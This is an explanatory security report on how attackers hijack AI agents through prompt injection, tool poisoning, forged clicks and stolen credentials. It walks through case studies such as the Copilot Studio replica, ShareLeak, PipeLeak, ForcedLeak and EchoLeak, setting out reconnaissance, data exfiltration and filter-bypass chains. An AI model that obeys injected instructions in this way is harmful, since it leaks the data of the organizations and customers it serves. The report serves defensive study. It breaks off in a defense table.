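# How compromised AI agents are used to expose and exploit weaknesses in an organization's systems

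## What a compromised AI agent is and why attackers want one

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, often over many steps. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching email, querying a database or running a command. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort support tickets, summarize documents and write software. An agent needs access to the organization's systems to do this work, so it usually holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a system and grant access.

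A compromised agent is one whose actions an attacker can steer. The attacker might gain this control by emailing it instructions, tampering with one of its tools or copying its keys. Because the agent can already open internal files and call internal software, the attacker can explore and use them without breaking into each system separately.

Researchers described the central weakness in 2022 and 2023, when companies were just starting to connect chatbots to search engines and mailboxes. By May 2026, governments were addressing it too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns organizations about agents that act for someone else.

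### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so developers surround it with a program that can. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles the model's input, called a prompt, from the developer's instructions, a description of every available tool, some facts about the computer and the user's request. The model then either answers the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model answers the user. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the user writes again, the program includes the earlier messages and tool results in the prompt along with the new message.

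Many agents also have a memory, which is text that the program saves and reloads in later sessions. Credentials are usually stored in the program or its configuration files, where the tools can use them.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, put the loop into notation. Let T be the user's task. At step t the agent has a context H_t, made up of T, all its earlier actions A_1 to A_(t−1), and all its earlier observations O_1 to O_(t−1), where an observation is whatever a tool returned. The model, written π, draws the next action from a probability distribution that depends on that context:

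A_t ~ π(· | H_t)

The tools run, and their results O_t join the context for step t+1. The next action therefore depends on everything in H_t, and outsiders write part of H_t. An assistant asked to summarize today's unread mail, for example, has to read all of it, including messages from strangers.

### Instructions and data in the same text

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers learned to use parameterized queries, which set the command in advance so that the database treats the visitor's entry only as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model processes one sequence of tokens (words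 or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Nothing in that process marks some tokens as commands and others as data. If a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV and then supplies the CV, a sentence hidden in the CV can also work as an instruction.

Vendors try to rank the text by priority. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But a role indicates how much weight the model should give an item, and the model can get this wrong. David C sees this kind of training as an attempt to add a distinction to a technology that lacks one, and thinks it very possible that the problem will never be eliminated.

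Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into embarrassing output. He says developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem.

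In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the agent's own input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email, web page or support ticket. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside content, an attacker only needs to leave text where the model will fetch it. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user.

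The researchers tested the idea on a mock assistant built on OpenAI models, with tools for web search, email, an address book and stored notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding text in web pages that it could read from a browser sidebar. Injected instructions steered both systems. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but complied when it read similar text on a web page. In the mock assistant, one injected email made the assistant send the same injection to the user's contacts. Another injection made it fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. A third made it save the injection in its stored notes, which compromised it again when it read them after a reset.

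These demonstrations used models from early 2023, several of them with simulated tools, and they don't measure how often such an attack would work. One attack was weak even then. Text planted in a software package could influence GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, but much less so inside a larger program. The account of the mechanism still holds. In the notation above, the attacker changes an observation O_t and leaves the model, the developer's instructions and the user's request alone. The same model then generates its next action from an altered context.

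He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of injection. Some make the agent call a tool that the user's task doesn't need, as when a request to summarize email leads to a money transfer. Others change only what goes into a tool the task does need, so that when the user asks the agent to publish a summary, it publishes the attacker's words. Removing unneeded tools helps only against the first kind.

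### Routes to control

Prompt injection through content is the best-known way to steer an agent, but there are at least five others.

- An attacker can place instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email or a shared document, and wait.
- An attacker who supplies a tool can write instructions into its description, which goes into the prompt along with the rest. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave this the name "tool poisoning".
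- An attacker can plant text in the agent's configuration or memory. Codex loads project files such as AGENTS.md into its prompt, as InfoQ (2026) notes, and Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document from one web search can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later.
- Malware that already runs on a computer can start the agent on that machine and give it a task, much as the owner would.
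- A program can forge the user action that sets an agent to work. Manifold Security, a security company, showed this in July 2026 with faked clicks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.
- An attacker can steal the keys or tokens with which an agent identifies itself, and then act under its name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners see the danger where organizations leave such keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

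Neither tool poisoning nor forged clicks depend on a careless user opening the wrong message. Invariant Labs, which sells security products for agents, studied the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data from many suppliers. Its researchers built a tool that supposedly added two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. In the tool's description, they put instructions for the model to read private files, including a login key, and pass their contents along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the key. In a second test, a malicious tool's description in the prompt was enough to make the agent redirect messages it sent through a separate, trustworthy email tool. The agent never had to call the malicious tool. A supplier can also change a description after the user has approved the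 tool, so checking it at installation does not ensure that it stays safe.

According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude for Chrome let Anthropic's website start any of nine fixed tasks when the user clicked a certain element. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The extension did not check whether a person or a script had produced the click, so another browser extension with access to the site could start a task by forging the click. The user still had to approve the task in the default mode, but it ran silently in a mode called "Act without asking". Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode. Anthropic had not shipped a patch as of July 14, 2026.

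Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection, which seems imprecise because the attacker writes no text and can only choose among prompts that Anthropic wrote. A model that resisted every injected instruction would still run the task. The flaw is in the software around the model, so better model training cannot prevent this kind of attack.

### Finding weak points and using them

An attacker may use a compromised agent to find weak points by learning which tools, files, accounts and other agents exist and what each can reach. The attacker may also use the agent to exploit a weak point, for instance by reading a file, running a tool or enlisting another agent.

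In May 2025, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a set of test attacks on an investment assistant it had built from three agents. One agent talked to customers and assigned work, one gathered news from the web, and one managed share portfolios with a database and a tool for running code. The researchers tried nine attacks, nearly all of them in the role of an ordinary customer. Three attacks only extracted information: the list of agents, each agent's instructions, and the format of each tool's inputs and outputs. The other six used the agents' tools to reach a private web server through the news agent's page reader, take credential files and a cloud access token through the code tool, extract a table from the database, open another customer's records, and leak a user's conversation history through a malicious web page.

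Unit 42 built the assistant twice, on two different agent frameworks, and traced most of the weaknesses to design and configuration, not to the frameworks themselves. It also found that an attacker could succeed with a plain request, without prompt injection, if the developer had set loose limits.

Attackers can use a compromised agent both to learn about an organization's systems and to act on them, and in practice the two overlap. For example, if an agent's page reader has free access to the internal network, an attacker can use it to fetch one document or to try many addresses and map the network. Information is also valuable on its own. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. Its *Tool Definitions* explains that a list of an agent's tools shows an attacker what actions are possible, what data the agent can reach and whether it can send data out,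 such as by email. That helps the attacker choose among agents. *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, also from MITRE, gives asking the agent as a simple way to get this list. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* covers a next step, in which the attacker uses the agent's tools to search documents, code and chat messages for passwords that people have left there.

An intruder on an ordinary server has to explore to learn what is connected to it. An agent's prompt already contains much of this information, and developers cannot simply remove it, because the model needs a description of a tool to call it. Attackers appear to understand this. Zenity Labs, an agent security research group, has reported outsiders scanning companies' AI systems and treats the scans as a discovery phase before tool abuse or hijacking.

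### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security researchers called this kind of misuse a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program is tricked into using its own access for someone who lacks that access. Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the term. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, customers could run a compiler (a program that translates code) and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

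Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the system, and could not keep them apart. The essay's remedy is a "capability", a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. Customers could then pass on only the permissions they had.

An agent is in the same position as the compiler, except that more parties can direct it. Its operator gives it access, its user gives it a task, and anyone whose text reaches the prompt may be able to redirect it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because these sources of authority mix across the whole prompt, whereas in the classical case an engineer can find the place where the two authorities mix and fix it.

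The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an invented company whose purchasing agent has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing what it has permission to do, and the company is slow to notice.

### The lethal trifecta

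According to Willison, an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this the "lethal trifecta". Each part is ordinary. Private data is often the reason for having the agent, and untrusted content can be any incoming email. The agent can send data out through a web request, an image that loads from the attacker's server, or a link for the user to click.

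One tool can supply all three. Willison's example is an MCP connection to GitHub, the site where programmers share code. An agent using it could read public issue reports that anyone can write, access private code, and publish changes containing the private material. Security people call this last step exfiltration, which means moving data to a place the attacker can read. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the exfiltration route, without making the model less susceptible to attack. A customer who connects tools from several vendors may open a new route that no single vendor controls.

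Willison presents the trifecta as a test for data theft. It is less useful for assessing damage inside the organization. The purchasing agent could approve a false payment without sending the attacker any documents, and an agent that can delete files can do harm without an outside connection.

### Insiders and outside attackers

The guidance from agencies in five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate, compares a compromised agent to an "insider threat", the term for an employee or contractor who abuses legitimate access. The agencies say such an agent can take data out, disable defenses or assist other attacks while it appears to function normally. Perimeter defenses and alarms for unusual logins do little against it because it is already inside the organization's systems, operating under its own name. The agencies conclude that organizations should keep agents to low-risk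 tasks.

Attackers can turn an agent against its organization more easily than an employee, who usually needs a motive and some time to become disloyal. A single message can be enough, and the agent may behave normally again in the next session.

A compromised agent also differs from an AI system that the attacker runs, because it belongs to the victim and has the victim's access from the start. The attacker's own agent starts with no access and must find or steal a way in. Unit 42 expects attackers to use such agents to gather information about a target from social media, leaked data and exposed systems. Anthropic has disclosed an espionage campaign of this general type. Chu mentions the campaign, but the survey leaves most criminal uses of AI, such as automated phishing, to a separate literature. One attack can involve both kinds of agent, if an attacker's AI writes the message that compromises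 a company's agent.

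## A customer service agent that revealed its tools and customer records

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey & Company used for customer service. McKinsey had built it in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents from plain-English instructions instead of code. The agent monitored a mailbox for client requests. When one arrived, the agent looked up the client's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that consultant the request with the relevant background, all without an employee's involvement.

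Zenity Labs built a simplified replica of McKinsey's agent and attacked the replica, never touching the original or the data of McKinsey's clients. The researchers connected the replica to a Salesforce test system (Mitchell, 2025, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*). Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and sales contacts. The experiment shows what an attacker can do with an agent of this general design, but McKinsey may have protected its own version in ways that the replica lacked.

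The replica ran whenever an email reached its inbox. Anyone could write to the inbox because customers had to be able to reach it. The agent had a file listing the support representative for each account, a tool for fetching Salesforce records and a tool for sending email. It could email anyone, although its job only required it to email the company's own representatives. Zenity checked that the replica behaved as expected before attacking it.

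### The attack in two stages

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack that took four emails. Instructions in the first led the agent to email the sender the names of its knowledge sources, which are the files and sites that a Copilot Studio agent consults for answers. A second, very similar email led the agent to send a list of its tools, including the Salesforce and email tools that Zenity had connected and a search tool that Copilot Studio uses internally.

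The other two emails used those names. One told the agent to reply with the contents of the file of account representatives, and the agent sent back the whole file within seconds. The other told it how to use the Salesforce tool and where to send the results, and the agent returned full customer records. Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack, meaning one that needs no action by the victim. The agent ran automatically when mail arrived, so no employee had to open anything.

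The agent leaked small amounts of data. The file had about ten rows, though Zenity says the agent could leak about a hundred at a time. The Salesforce email held dozens of records, as many as would fit. Zenity describes this as exfiltrating the company's entire CRM, but one email of records doesn't show that. Extracting a large database would take many such emails, and each would give the company another chance to notice.

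Zenity sells security software for agents, so it has a reason to make the danger look large. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because so many are overhyped, but calls Zenity's report sobering reading. Microsoft also reproduced the behavior, which is better evidence than Zenity's claim alone.

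### Reconnaissance of an agent's own tools

Zenity's first two emails were reconnaissance, the part of an attack in which the attacker studies the target before acting on it. They took no customer data, and Zenity places them in the discovery phase of MITRE's framework for describing attacks. The replies showed that the agent would follow a stranger's instructions and could send mail outside the company. The tool names in them also let an attacker specify which tool to call, what to fetch and where to send it. Without knowing that the agent could reach Salesforce, an attacker would have to ask for customer data in general terms and hope that the model picked the right tool.

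The second stage might have worked without the first. Zenity describes no attempt to skip the first stage. The model already had the tool descriptions in its prompt, so a vaguer request might have worked some of the time.

Microsoft's own security researchers describe the same sequence in an example of a support chatbot on a public website (Microsoft, 2026). The chatbot is open to visitors who haven't logged in, and its knowledge base contains customer information. An attacker questions it to find out what it can reach, then extracts the contents. Microsoft calls the first step "capability reconnaissance" and says that its security software, Microsoft Defender, detects the probing and blocks the tool calls that follow. But a chatbot can list its tools in an ordinary reply without calling them, so blocking tool calls seems better suited to stopping the extraction than the reconnaissance.

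Questioning an agent can reveal its weaknesses as well as its contents. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported in August 2026 that researchers at the security company Varonis had repeatedly asked Microsoft's assistant about itself and so found a way to attack it. The attack, which Varonis named CoSnitch, used malicious links and text planted in the assistant's memory to get past its safeguards. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

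An attacker first has to find an agent. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a post that accompanied Zenity's conference talks in August 2025, says the researchers used a scanning tool to find more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell reports Zenity's warning that these agents remained wide open to similar injections. However, the figure only counts agents that outsiders could find. It doesn't show what each agent could reach, and one that only answers questions about opening hours would give an attacker little to steal. Neither account says how many of the agents Zenity tested.

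### What Microsoft's fix changed

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behavior on March 13 and issued a fix on April 24. It rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty for reporting it.

Microsoft did not explain the fix in detail. From its own tests, Zenity concluded that it consisted mainly of a classifier, a program that examines incoming text and blocks what looks like prompt injection. The emails that Zenity had used stopped working. *Pwn the Enterprise* defines "fixed" to mean only that the particular injection no longer works. An attacker can reword an instruction, translate it or hide it in an innocent topic, and Zenity expects some versions to get past any filter. Mitchell quotes Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, who, like David C, expects the weakness to persist.

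Filtering incoming text also does not change the agent's access. An email that gets past the filter reaches an agent that still has the same tools and records and can still write to strangers. An owner could not simply remove the email tool, because the replica needed it for its normal work.

Zenity advises owners to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. That works for an internal mailbox, but a customer service inbox has to accept mail from people the company doesn't know. Blocking outgoing mail to external addresses would have suited this agent better. It only needed to write to colleagues, so the block would have stopped all four replies without interfering with its work.

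Microsoft offers a check that runs after the filter. Before a Copilot Studio agent calls a tool, the platform can send Defender the planned action, its inputs and the results of earlier steps, and Defender allows or blocks the call. In Microsoft's example, Defender stops a finance agent from searching its files on an outsider's instructions. The agent handles every message sent to an invoice mailbox, a design very similar to Zenity's replica. Microsoft gives no figures for how often the check misses an attack.

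### A travel agent that took orders in chat

In December 2025, eight months after Microsoft's fix, the security company Tenable described an attack on another Copilot Studio agent (*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, 2025). Tenable had built the agent to book trips and filled it with invented customers and card numbers. The attacker was a customer typing into the chat. The agent could read and change reservations stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists, and it replied directly in the chat.

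During reconnaissance, the researchers first asked the agent plainly to reveal its tools, and it would not. They then reworded the request using a variant of a known injection, and the agent listed every action it could perform, with descriptions.

The customer data was easier to get. Tenable had given the agent a tool that fetches only one reservation at a time, expecting this to keep customers from seeing each other's bookings. When the researchers asked for three reservations by number, the agent ran the tool three times and returned all three, including the card details. As in some of Unit 42's tests, a plain request was enough. The tool didn't check whether a reservation belonged to the person asking. Web developers have long known this mistake from ordinary sites, where a visitor can change a number in a web address and see someone else's account.

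Tenable then changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to zero. Customers needed to edit their dates and number of guests, and the tool that let them do this could also edit the price field. The loss came from the agent's ability to change records, not from anything it disclosed. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's updates to particular fields, even if the company has to split up its data to do so.

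### Public forms at Microsoft and Salesforce

An attacker can target an agent through a public form that the agent reads, without talking to the agent or knowing its email address. In April 2026, Capsule Security, a startup that sells monitoring for agents, published two attacks of this kind. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes both.

Capsule named the first one ShareLeak. The attacker wrote instructions in the comment field of a SharePoint form, and a Copilot Studio agent processed the submission. The agent could read connected SharePoint lists containing customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and it emailed this data to the attacker through Outlook. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) adds that the comment imitated a system message, the highest-priority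 kind, and that Copilot Studio joined it to the agent's real instructions without cleaning it first.

Two defenses failed in Capsule's tests. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. Data loss prevention software, which watches for sensitive information leaving a company, did not react because the agent had been tricked into sending the email through an approved Outlook action.

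Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 15, 2026. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which lists the flaw in the public catalog of software flaws, appeared a week later. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. Security teams use catalog numbers to track what they need to fix, but Capsule considers it highly unusual for a vendor to assign one to a prompt injection flaw in an agent-building platform.

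Some coverage overstated the case. The VentureBeat article presents the leak as a result of Capsule's testing, and neither it nor CSO Online describes a successful attack on the patched system. But VentureBeat's title can be read to mean that the patch failed, and Claw Times says the patch did not fully prevent exfiltration. The published accounts describe researchers' demonstrations and name no victim, but OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the findings as an incident with realized harm.

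Capsule's second attack, PipeLeak, worked on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents. The attacker filled in a public form that a company uses to collect details of possible customers, known as sales leads. Later, an employee asked the agent to review the lead. The agent read other leads from the CRM and emailed them out, and the employee saw no sign of it. Capsule says it found no limit on how many records the agent would send.

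Researchers had already used forms against Salesforce at least twice. In August 2025, Zenity demonstrated an attack on Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, by planting text in forms that turn public requests into support cases. When a sales representative asked Einstein about open cases, the text made it replace the email addresses in their company's contact records with addresses the attacker controlled. Einstein sent no data out, but the company's future messages to its customers would pass through the attacker's server. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

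In September 2025, another research team, Noma Labs, used the description field of a lead form to make Agentforce leak CRM data in an attack called ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) explains that the data went to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. The domain had expired, so anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Salesforce responded by enforcing its list of trusted web addresses. According to Capsule, PipeLeak avoided this restriction because it sent the data by email.

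Salesforce called that route "configuration-specific" and said customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected that an agent that needs approval for every operation is hardly an agent. That objection is fair, but it applies much less to requiring approval only for outgoing email. Claw Times reported that Salesforce later said it had fixed the scenario Capsule described and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions.

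In September 2026, Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported a further set of Agentforce flaws, called SalesBleed, that exposed CRM data through the domain name system (DNS) rather than email. Computers use DNS to look up the network address behind a website's name. An attacker who controls a domain can receive data hidden in the names that a computer looks up, even if the computer never opens a page there. Confirming emails does not block this route. The attack began much as earlier ones had. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, describes a malicious lead that sat in Salesforce until an employee asked the AI to process it.

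Poireault calls the SalesBleed flaws zero-click, and Zenity used the same label for its Einstein attack. This stretches the term, since an employee has to ask the agent about the planted record. *Pwn the Enterprise* defines the term more loosely, as an attack the victim has no practical way to avoid. Needing an employee's question offers little protection, because reviewing new leads is routine work. But the attacker has to wait for someone to ask, whereas Zenity's replica acted as soon as the mail arrived.

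### Login tokens in a customer thread

Sometimes an attacker can collect the data from a place where the agent normally posts its answers. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, a 2026 article from the security company Trend Micro, describes a hypothetical company that has connected an agent to its main database to help sort support tickets. An attacker files a ticket, and the agent reads it, fetches authentication tokens from the database and posts them as a comment in a public customer thread. These tokens show a system that a user has already logged in, so anyone who copies one may be able to act as that user.

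Park calls this pattern "return-to-tool", after return-oriented programming, an older technique in which an attacker builds a harmful program from pieces of code already on the machine. Here the attacker uses the agent's approved tools in the same way. The ticket contains ordinary prose, so a firewall has nothing to recognize, and it has no effect until the agent reads it.

Park also argues that access controls can't prevent the leak, because they restrict which tables an agent can open but not which rows it can read. This seems too pessimistic. An agent that sorts tickets has no obvious need for a table of login tokens, and least privilege, which limits each user or program to the access its task requires, would keep it out. The argument is stronger for customer records, since an agent that serves every customer may well need the whole table.

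Park says the scenario is not hypothetical and cites a package that connects agents to PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The package was supposed to let agents read data without changing it, but it had a flaw that let them get around that limit. The flaw had been public for more than a year, and developers had downloaded the package more than 100,000 times. Trend Micro reported the problem in January 2026, and the package disappeared from Docker Hub, the site that distributed it, shortly afterward. The download count doesn't show how many companies ran the package with an agent that reads outsiders' tickets, and Park names none that lost data this way. Park's point about old flaws is still a good one, because a bug that only a database administrator could trigger becomes a bigger risk when anyone who files a ticket can influence the queries an agent writes.

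Trend Micro tried two similar attacks. In one, a support ticket made the agent encrypt every email address in a customer table with a key that only the attacker held, which is ransomware without a malicious program. In the other, text hidden in a passport image made an identity-checking agent leak other people's records. The researchers ran the passport attack on 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and it succeeded at least partly against models from nearly every vendor. Models refused some wordings of the attack but not others, so the attacker could keep trying until one worked.

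## An email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose internal files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. Only a company's employees can use it, so an outsider can't question it the way a customer could question Tenable's travel agent. But Copilot reads employees' email, which anyone can send. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the startup Aim Security, found that one email could make Copilot send a company's internal data to an outsider. The team named the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw it exploits is listed in the public catalog of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

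### How a stranger's email joins internal files

Copilot answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches for material relevant to the question and adds what it finds to the prompt, which the language model uses to write an answer. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, says Copilot can search the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Copilot can open only what the employee has permission to open.

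Microsoft has not published the details of Copilot's search. Many such systems use embeddings, and Ravia assumes the same for simplicity. A separate model turns each passage of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that passages about similar subjects get similar vectors. The system does the same with the user's question and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage d is cosine similarity:

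cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is near 1 when the two vectors point the same way, regardless of who wrote the passage. If an employee asks about parental leave, a stranger's email on the subject can rank beside the personnel department's document, and both go into the prompt.

The permission system does not prevent this, because employees are allowed to read their own mail. It controls what Copilot may fetch for an employee, but not how one fetched text can influence what the model does with another when it reads them together.

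### The chain from inbox to attacker

Microsoft ran a classifier to catch prompt injection before it reached the model. Aim's email got past it by addressing the human recipient, like an ordinary business request, and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia, like Zenity, considers such text hard to filter and adds that good examples for training a classifier are scarce. Office mail is also full of legitimate instructions from one person to another.

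Next, the email had to turn up in a search. An email about one subject matches few questions, so Aim wanted its text to match many, a technique it calls "RAG spraying". An attacker can do this with many emails, or with one long email that the system splits into passages. Aim sent a long email with sections on routine office subjects, such as onboarding new staff and taking leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. Copilot retrieved the email when the researchers asked about various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

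Aim's team had considered a subtler method that relied on small misspellings. These hardly affect a language model's understanding of a passage, but they can greatly change how an embedding search places it. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between two phrases on unrelated subjects. Aim couldn't tune the misspellings against Copilot without knowing which embedding model Copilot used.

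Once in the prompt, the instructions in Aim's email directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information it could access. The attacker needed no reconnaissance because the model had access to internal material that the attacker couldn't see. Zenity's researchers, by contrast, had collected the names of tools and files from their target before asking for the contents.

Copilot could not send email by itself, so Aim used the answer that Copilot displayed to get the data out. A web address can carry extra text. If Copilot writes a link to the attacker's server and puts the data in the address, clicking the link sends the data to that server, which can record it. To prevent this, Microsoft had made Copilot remove outside links from its answers. However, Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format answers, has several ways to write a link, and Microsoft's filter missed the less common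 ones.

Aim now had an attack that needed one click. To eliminate the click, the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead of a link. A browser requests a page's images as soon as it displays the page, so the data would leave without any action by the employee. The filter also missed the less common notation for images.

The last barrier was Copilot's content security policy, a list sent by a website to the browser of the domains from which the page may load content. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft domains were, and some Microsoft services will fetch an outside address on request. Aim found one in SharePoint that worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found one in Teams that required nothing from the employee. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams, also acting as a confused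 deputy, passed the request and the data on to the attacker's server.

The email also included a request that the reader not mention it, and Copilot left it out of its cited sources. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study by researchers at George Washington University, reports that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Aim calls EchoLeak a zero-click attack. The employee did not have to open the email, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which makes the attack sound less dependent on the employee than it was. Only data in Copilot's context at that point could leak, meaning the chat history, the files it had fetched and details such as the user's name. If the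 employee asked about time off, Copilot might retrieve the email but little sensitive data, though anything confidential discussed earlier in the same chat could still leak.

### Severity, repair and evidence of use

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, after spending about three months working out how Copilot worked. Goldman reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May, and Aim published its findings on June 11. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for a fix. He said this was partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers did not have to install the patch.

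Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). In both assessments, the attack was easy, needed no account and could expose a great deal of information. Microsoft gave the higher score because it also judged that the damage spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could make limited changes to data.

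No evidence has emerged that real attackers used EchoLeak. Microsoft said it had found none, as SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. Microsoft is best placed to know because the traffic passed through its own services, but customers can do little to check. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The term fits in that companies were using Copilot at the time, but the only known attackers were Aim's researchers.

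Aim has given conflicting answers about whether organizations using Copilot could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organizations could set Copilot to ignore external emails. If so, they could have protected themselves, but they would have lost Copilot's help with most mail from customers and suppliers.

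### Whether "LLM scope violation" is a new flaw

Aim coined the term "LLM scope violation" for the attack's central step, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an outsider's email made the model search internal material for secrets.

The underlying flaw was already known. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open protected files for it, much like Hardy's 1988 account of the compiler. Ravia also accepts that indirect prompt injection is the best existing category for the attack, and Microsoft classified it as ordinary injection. In a note on the disclosure, Willison (2025) says the pattern is not new and doesn't particularly warrant its own term. Willison had seen similar thefts in a dozen products and counts EchoLeak as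 another case of the lethal trifecta.

Ravia defends the term by comparing it to "stack overflow", the name for one kind of buffer overflow, an old class of flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Singling out stack overflows helped engineers build a specific defense, the stack canary, a value that the program checks for signs of overwriting. Ravia hopes that a narrower name will likewise lead to guardrails against outside text that causes an AI system to retrieve internal data. Aim sells such guardrails, so it has a commercial interest in the term being adopted.

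The definition is harder to apply than the comparison suggests because it depends on consent. Suppose a customer emails to ask when an order will ship, and an employee tells Copilot to draft a reply. The customer's text leads Copilot to look up internal data, but the employee intended that. A guardrail against scope violations would have to judge what the employee wanted and where the answer will go, which is harder than checking whether a canary has changed. The term reasonably describes one thing that prompt injection can do. The new part of EchoLeak was the complete chain, which got through several recommended protections in a widely used product.

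### Which link each defense would break

Reddy and Gujral propose eight defenses and indicate which steps of the attack each would stop. They based this assessment on published accounts and ran no experiments, although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests". The table restates their assessment in plain words. "Relay" means using a trusted Microsoft service to pass the request on.

| Defense | Links it would break, according to Reddy and Gujral | Stops the automatic leak? |
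|---|---|---|
| Label outside text so that the model does not obey it | Classifier bypass, scope violation | No |
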